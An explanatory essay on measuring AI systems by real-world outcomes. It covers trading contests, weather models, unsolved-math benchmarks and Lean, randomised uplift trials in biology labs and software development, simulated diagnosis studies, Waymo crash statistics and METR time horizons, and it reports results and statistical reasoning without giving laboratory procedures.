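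The thousands of decisions behind these results aren't independent tests, because major cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. Much of a model's return therefore depends on whether it bet on the whole market going up or down. Nof1 noticed that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, a habit that makes a trader look more skilled when prices happen to rise during the fortnight than when they fall. Nof1 also warned that the period was short and that early success might be luck. In ThinkAdvisor (2026), Jim Moran, who writes about investment data, made the same complaint about most public trading contests.

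Wang's study measured the luck directly by running the same models repeatedly over three past periods in the US stock market. Two runs of one model that differed only in the random numbers behind its choices ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. None of the 91 runs showed statistically significant *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. The models' individual trades did about as well as random stocks from the same industries. The models were small and mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better.

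Backtests like this one have to handle dates carefully. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date. But many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, and with the correct times the rule lost 0.07% per trade. A live contest doesn't have this problem, but a model released next year can't trade live on the same days as this year's models.

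### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has had time to deal with many of these problems. Stations, balloons and satellites produce new measurements every day in many places, and forecasters can't influence them. Weather services have scored their forecasts for decades, so a new model can be compared with strong forecasts whose accuracy is well known.

AI passed that test quickly. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of past weather, beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The comparison covered a period after GraphCast's training data ended. Such a backtest is much safer than one with a language model, whose training text may include accounts of the events it is tested on. The European centre has run its own AI model alongside the physics-based one since February 2025.

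A weather model's average accuracy can hide poor forecasts on unusual days. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that the European physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and other AI models. The AI models tended to underestimate record heat, and their errors were larger when the heat exceeded the previous record by more. This is probably because their training data contained nothing so extreme, whereas the physics-based model uses equations that still hold in record conditions. The AI models in the study date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

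Testing on extremes also needs care. If evaluators look only at days when a record was broken, a forecaster who predicts a record every day will seem to be right every time, so they also have to count false alarms.

### Unsolved mathematics

A mathematics problem can stay open for decades even if a computer could check a solution in a second. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that two, three or four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample in 1966 after a long computer search, and anyone can check it with a calculator: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

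The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath Tier 4 knew the answers, but nobody knows the answers to FrontierMath: Open Problems, so each contributor supplies a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI said on its podcast that the hard part is thinking of suitable problems, because they must be unsolved and interesting, and a program must be able to verify a solution. The last requirement excludes much of mathematics. For example, a program can check a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, but if the conjecture had been true, no list of numbers could have proved it.

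Besides ranking models, the tests are meant to produce solutions worth a closer look, so Epoch AI selects problems that have a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as "new ideas". A checking program can't determine whether a solution contains a new idea, because a clever argument and a huge search may produce the same numbers.

OpenAI tried unsolved problems on a much larger scale in October 2026. It released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or advanced about 9% of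 them. The Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves about 400 papers for people to check by reading.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean and other proof checkers work on proofs written in a formal language, with every step spelled out. A small core program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It applies the same rules however long the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it, and it would have caught a sign error in a formal proof. If Lean accepts a complete proof without extra assumptions, the formal statement is true for practical purposes.

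People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if somebody writes the theorem for natural numbers without excluding zero, a model can "disprove" it in one line with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean will correctly accept the disproof because the statement as written is false. Mistakes in long definitions are much harder to spot, and a model that tries thousands of problems will probably find some of them.

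Somebody also has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it tested the model's ability to search the literature.

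Lean doesn't measure a result's importance, either. It checks proofs of minor lemmas and famous theorems the same way. A count of solved problems also gives them equal weight, so 372 results could include several major advances or none. Mathematicians have to read the results to judge their importance, and they may take years to agree.

### Why there is no pass mark

An examiner can set a pass mark because earlier candidates have shown what a competent person can do. On a test of unsolved problems, however, the human score is always zero, because a problem is removed once a mathematician solves it. A model that solves one of the remaining problems beats the human score, but it isn't necessarily a better mathematician than the people who solved the removed ones.

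Nobody knows the highest possible score either. Some problems may be unsolvable with any foreseeable method, and a few may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős could therefore be a poor result, or it could be most of what anyone could have solved that year.

Comparing models is also difficult, because once a problem is solved it becomes an ordinary benchmark question whose answer can leak. The next model therefore has to be tested on the remaining problems, which are probably harder, so it may score lower than its predecessor even if it is better at mathematics.

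## Separating the AI's contribution from everything else

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost money under an AI manager, but it might have lost even more under a person with the same lease and the same few customers. To blame or credit the AI, an evaluator has to know what would have happened without it. The AI's effect is the difference between the two:

effect = result with the AI − result without the AI

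Nobody can observe both results for the same café in the same summer, so the missing one has to be estimated from other data. In the trial of Insilico's lung drug rentosertib, the placebo group provided that estimate.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is rarely enough to show what the AI contributed. Suppose a company offers an AI tool to 100 analysts and half of them start using it. The users finish 12 reports a month and the others finish 9. If the users were already the quicker half and finished 11 a month before they had the tool, it has probably added one report a month, not three. Comparing the users only with their own past can also mislead, because this month's reports may have been easier.

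Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin flip decides who gets the tool, quick analysts are equally likely to end up in either group, and so are people with advantages nobody thought to measure. Both groups also face the same month's reports. The analysts without the tool are the control group, and the difference between the two groups' average results estimates *uplift*, the improvement in people's results caused by access to an AI. Because this estimate is an average, it can hide the fact that a tool helps half of its users and hinders the rest.

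### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. Governments and AI companies worry that AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills, but earlier studies had mostly tested whether it helps them write plans or find information.

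The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

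The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and they had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people judging their samples did not, because two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial had ended, but this is less worrying because they did so before learning who had been in which group.

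The table combines the main result from Hong and colleagues with the rates for single tasks from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
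| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

In the main result, four people succeeded with AI and five without. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. One more success in the AI group would have almost closed the gap, and two more would have reversed it.

The AI group did better on four of the five single tasks, but if AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, it would still do better on at least four of them about 19% of the time. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. This provides much less evidence than 22 independent comparisons would, because a participant who gets stuck early misses every later step.

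The difference was clearest for growing cells, but it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 standard (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, and P fell to 0.025. Excluding dropouts can undo the benefits of random assignment, for example if AI keeps weaker participants from giving up. Here 13 people dropped out of the AI group and 12 out of the other, so the distortion is probably small. But testing several tasks makes it more likely that one will pass the 0.05 standard by luck.

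Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that a participant with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it is probably the best single summary of the trial. It suggests that AI most likely gave a modest benefit, though it may well have given none, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

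### Why test scores promised more

Experts had expected a bigger effect, partly because of benchmark results. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, by Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial. Participants could use o3, but it made no clear difference to whether they finished.

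Researchers at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio led a study that gave novices similar models but tested the novices on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had beaten the experts, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%.

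The study's headline claim is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% accuracy means odds of 0.053 and 17% means odds of 0.205. The second odds are close to four times the first, but 17% accuracy is only about three and a half times 5%. The groups were also small. Ten people answered most of the question sets, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without, and 47 others did the programming and longer tasks. These weaknesses probably don't account for gains this large.

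One possible reason AI helped so much on the computer and so little in the laboratory is that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. In the Scale AI study, participants had to produce an answer, which a model can supply in full. Four in five novices with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, a model could explain how to keep cells healthy, but the participant still had to recognise when the cells were unhealthy and avoid contaminating them. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

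The novices may also have used the models badly. Someone with no training doesn't know which details to include in a question or when an answer is wrong, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. The Scale AI study partly supports this explanation, even for written work, because models alone often did better than novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. However, laboratory participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so telling them to use it more would probably not have helped.

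Mistakes by the models also affected the results. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Participants with AI requested their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Finally, the trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. The researchers had planned it for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. This explains why the main result is inconclusive, but it doesn't fully reconcile that result with the benchmark-based prediction. The novices' score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fivefold, and a gain that large is well outside the range that the pooled analysis supports.

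I think most of the disagreement comes from the difference between answering questions and carrying out tasks. Novices in the Scale AI study used the same generation of models and also used them imperfectly, but they still gained a great deal. In the laboratory, a good answer wasn't enough to complete the task.

Righetti concludes that money is not the main obstacle to running such trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, about the same order of magnitude as the estimated cost of leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench). People are harder to find, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. He suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks, which developers can run on every new model.

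Righetti also warns against treating a trial as conclusive. A trial measures a model together with its users, so the result may understate what the model could do for people who have had more time to learn or have better software built around it. The Active Site trial covered only novices doing established laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts with new research would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed procedure for judging their success against. Since safeguards take months to build, he wants AI companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

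### Developers who thought they were faster

Participants in a trial can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, gives an example.

Sixteen developers listed real tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers could not favour either condition.

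The developers had to describe each task before the coin flip. Earlier studies of real software work had counted lines of code or the number of changes, and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise such counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into two, without anybody getting more done. In METR's trial, the work was fixed in advance and the researchers compared the time it took:

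change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Economists' and machine learning experts' predictions were even further off, at cuts of 39% and 38%.

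Suppose a task took a developer 119 minutes with AI. By the trial's estimate, it would have taken 100 minutes without AI. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% thinks it would have taken about 149. The developer may know that the task took 119 minutes, but has no measured time without AI to check the guess against.

The developers reported their own working times, but if their belief in AI had biased those reports, it would presumably have made the AI tasks look quicker. The result is limited more by who and what METR tested. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held changes to high standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, before. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help in this one.

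In the biology laboratory, beliefs about AI also diverged from experience of using it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

One reason coding benchmarks differ from a developer's daily work is that passing the tests is only part of the job. METR had software maintainers review recent AI agents' fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese index of its research notes.

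### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the data gave an unreliable estimate of AI's effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

The estimates suggest a change. With AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than either estimate.

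The study was missing the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI. Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A randomised trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, even a perfectly randomised trial will find a saving of 10%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks, but the trial can't measure the time saved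 on tasks the developer leaves out.

Problems also arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others let an AI agent work on one task while they did something else, and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI and makes it harder to tell how much of the refusal came from better AI.

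METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may hardly matter to the project, and the researcher wouldn't have built it without AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much as without AI.

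These answers have the same weakness as the estimates of the developers who thought they were faster. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two and concluded that both were exaggerating. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The survey is useful for learning how people use AI, but I would not use it to settle how much AI helps them.

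METR's newest experiment avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model further training. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

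Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't keep the tasks that suited AI best out of the experiment. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was also a pilot with a single task, and its goal was to reduce a program's running time, which is easy to measure. AI agents tend to do well on goals of that kind.

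### Correct diagnoses and healthier patients

In medicine, a fair comparison can still fail to measure the outcome that matters. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

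The study has a comparison group, and the gaps are large. But it compares an AI with doctors, while a clinic usually needs to compare doctors who use an AI with doctors who don't. These comparisons can give very different results, as shown by the novices who did worse than the models they were using. The patients were also simulated, so they answered every question, took every test, had a diagnosis that somebody already knew, and could not get better or worse.

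Researchers running a trial in working clinics can have independent doctors look for mistakes in the records, or they can follow the patients to see whether they recover. Mistakes are much easier to count, but they are a proxy for health.

Preventing wrong diagnoses may improve the health of far fewer patients than the number of errors prevented. Suppose 10,000 patients see doctors who have an AI assistant and 10,000 see doctors who don't, and the AI cuts the number of wrong diagnoses from 2,000 to 1,500. Many wrong diagnoses do no lasting harm, because the illness passes anyway or the patient comes back and gets the right treatment. If one wrong diagnosis in 20 leaves a patient ill a month later who would otherwise have recovered, then 500 fewer wrong diagnoses mean 25 fewer ill patients at that point.

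Other patients stay ill despite a correct diagnosis. If 400 patients in the group without AI are still ill after a month, the trial would have to distinguish that number from 375 in the group with AI. Chance typically produces a gap of about 28 between counts of that size. The trial would therefore clearly show that AI reduced mistakes, but would almost certainly miss the improvement in patients' health.

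The count of mistakes can also fall with no benefit to patients. If the AI reminds doctors to write down why they chose a treatment, reviewers will find fewer apparent mistakes in the records, even though the treatment hasn't changed. A trial could partly guard against this by having a second doctor examine a random sample of patients, without knowing whether the first doctor had used AI. It would also need to record harm from the AI's advice, such as unnecessary tests, which a count of missed diagnoses leaves out.

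Random assignment by patient can also understate the AI's benefit, because a doctor who has AI for half of the day's patients will remember some of its advice when treating the other half, which makes the two groups more alike. Assigning whole clinics avoids most of this problem, but clinics differ in their patients and staff, and a study usually has far fewer clinics than patients.

### When there is no control group

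A control group is unnecessary when it is clear enough what would have happened without the AI. When an AI proves a theorem that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for decades, it is very unlikely that someone would have proved it the same week without the AI. The AI's contribution is harder to determine when it works on a proof with a mathematician, who might have found the proof alone a month later.

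A business owner can sometimes create a control group by introducing AI managers gradually. A chain with 40 shops could randomly choose 20 to get an AI manager this year and use the other 20 for comparison until they get one too. Andon Labs has only one café in Stockholm, so the closest substitute is the accounts of other new cafés nearby. These would at least show whether a loss in the first few months is normal, but they can't correct for visitors who came only because the manager was an AI.

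AI's contribution is even harder to isolate across an entire AI company. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it had no version of Anthropic without AI for comparison. It studied the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

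The company's own past serves as the control here, so METR had to rule out other changes that could have caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it could have added from 8% to about 150% of the old pace.

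Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about every other possible cause, whereas in a randomised trial they could see how random assignment made the comparison fair. METR says that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

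Economists' models are another substitute. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree.

A simplified model, which may differ from Kwa's, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose research output depends on code and on other work, such as choosing experiments, and coding has a weight of *a* between 0 and 1. If the other work stays the same and the amount of code rises eightfold, then

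uplift = 8ᵃ

Output doubles if the weight is one third, but rises by only about 50% if it is one fifth. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If half of today's code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and a weight of one third gives an uplift of about 1.6. The same problem led METR to fix the tasks in advance in its 2025 trial.

Evaluators can at least use records of people working with AI to put an upper bound on its effect. METR lists a study that aimed to do this for productivity, using 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent. An evaluator can estimate how long each piece of work would have taken by hand and add up the hours saved. The total is likely to be too high, because the staff would not have done some of that work without AI.

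## Small samples, slow results and changing models

A model can answer thousands of benchmark questions in an afternoon. Tests of real outcomes usually have far fewer cases, because each one needs a patient, a customer or a car on a road. Evaluators then have to wait for the results, and developers may replace the model in the meantime.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory task without AI, and a researcher wants to find out whether AI raises that to 10%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. That chance is the trial's *power*. Each group then needs roughly this many people:

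n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The formula gives about 430 people per group, or 860 in all. The Active Site trial of laboratory novices cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, so a trial with 860 would cost about $10.7 million at the same cost per person.

The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so smaller gains take many more people to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% takes nearly 1,500 people in each group.

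A trial that is too small can also exaggerate a benefit. With 75 people in each group, the difference between the groups has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 5 points, most such trials will find no significant difference, and any that find a significant benefit will overstate it.

### Failures that haven't happened yet

An evaluator who sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So after *n* cases without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If an AI agent handles 100 refunds without a mistake, that limit is about 3%, so a shop that uses the agent for 10,000 refunds a month could still get almost 300 of them wrong.

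*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to go that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

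Even very safe self-driving cars could fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. Over that distance, cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have about three deaths on average, and only a 5% chance of none. Cars twice as safe would have about a 78% chance of at least one death, and cars ten times as safe about a 26% chance. An evaluator can continue the test after a death, but one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

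Estimating the death rate itself takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if self-driving cars were about as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. The estimate requires 96 deaths, and safer cars have to drive further before that many occur. Measuring an AI by its failures therefore gets harder as the AI improves.

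### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 100 million of those miles came in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week.

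Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
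| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Luck matters when there are only three serious crashes, but the gap is so large that a rough 95% interval still puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. These counts include all crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver ran into a Waymo car.

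Waymo's safety results depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage figures from the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, also matched vehicle types, road types and locations.

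Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which city's human drivers it is compared with. Human drivers have 6.71 crashes with injuries per million miles in the San Francisco area Waymo serves, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local human rate but only 66% below the Phoenix rate.

Another adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to include the missing crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large.

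Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police records contained 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo knows how far each of its own cars has driven, so the fair comparison is crashed vehicles per mile. Using the lower human figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

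The comparison doesn't correct for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also uses the average human driver, including drunk and distracted ones. A sober taxi driver would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says no public data exist for that comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The record therefore can't show how they would do elsewhere.

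TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered roughly 50 million miles. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo had completed 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, which it said was too few to detect a significant difference, and its main comparison still combines deaths with serious injuries. By June 2026, even with no deaths, Waymo could have shown only that its rate was below about 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate in RAND's calculation. The fleet must have passed 275 million miles within about a week, but that distance is enough to show a rate as low as the human one only if nobody has died. The human rate is also a national figure that includes freeways, trucks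 and motorcycles, so it isn't the right comparison for robotaxis on city streets.

Kalra and Paddock said it was impossible to drive such distances *before* releasing the cars to consumers. Waymo's record is consistent with this, since the company collected most of these miles while carrying paying passengers.

### Models that change during the test

Waymo combines the miles driven with all versions of its software, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. To show that a new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles, the whole fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, which would take less than four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles, or about 16 months, and Waymo would probably have updated the software again by then.

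Language models change even faster, and METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, not how long the model takes.

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tested models on the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model that succeeds on 90% of tasks that take a person 10 minutes, half of those that take two hours and just over a fifth of those that take eight would have a 50% time horizon of two hours.

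From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose a trial takes eight months from enrolling its first participant to publication. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, in that time. If the best model at the start could do 27-hour tasks, the best one at publication could do tasks of about 126 hours. A finding that the first model didn't help people would then be weak evidence about whether the second would.

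However, a model with a time horizon 4.7 times as long isn't necessarily 4.7 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily over most of the remaining range. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

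Drug trials take years, but the drug stays the same. If regulators approve rentosertib after its phase 3 trial, doctors will prescribe the same molecule that patients took in the trial. The software that designed it will probably be long out of date, but that won't affect how well the drug works. In a trial of an AI assistant that advises doctors, however, the model may no longer be in use by the time the results show whether patients lived longer.

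### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR's own measure has too few tasks that are hard for newer models. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) stated early that year that models had nearly saturated even the expanded set.

Saturation widens the error range on METR's test, because finding the upper limit of a model's ability requires tasks that the model fails. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

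Adding longer tasks would help, but METR would first have to time people doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000 and require about eight years of full-time work. Lee also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on one test task, since many would have to quit their jobs.

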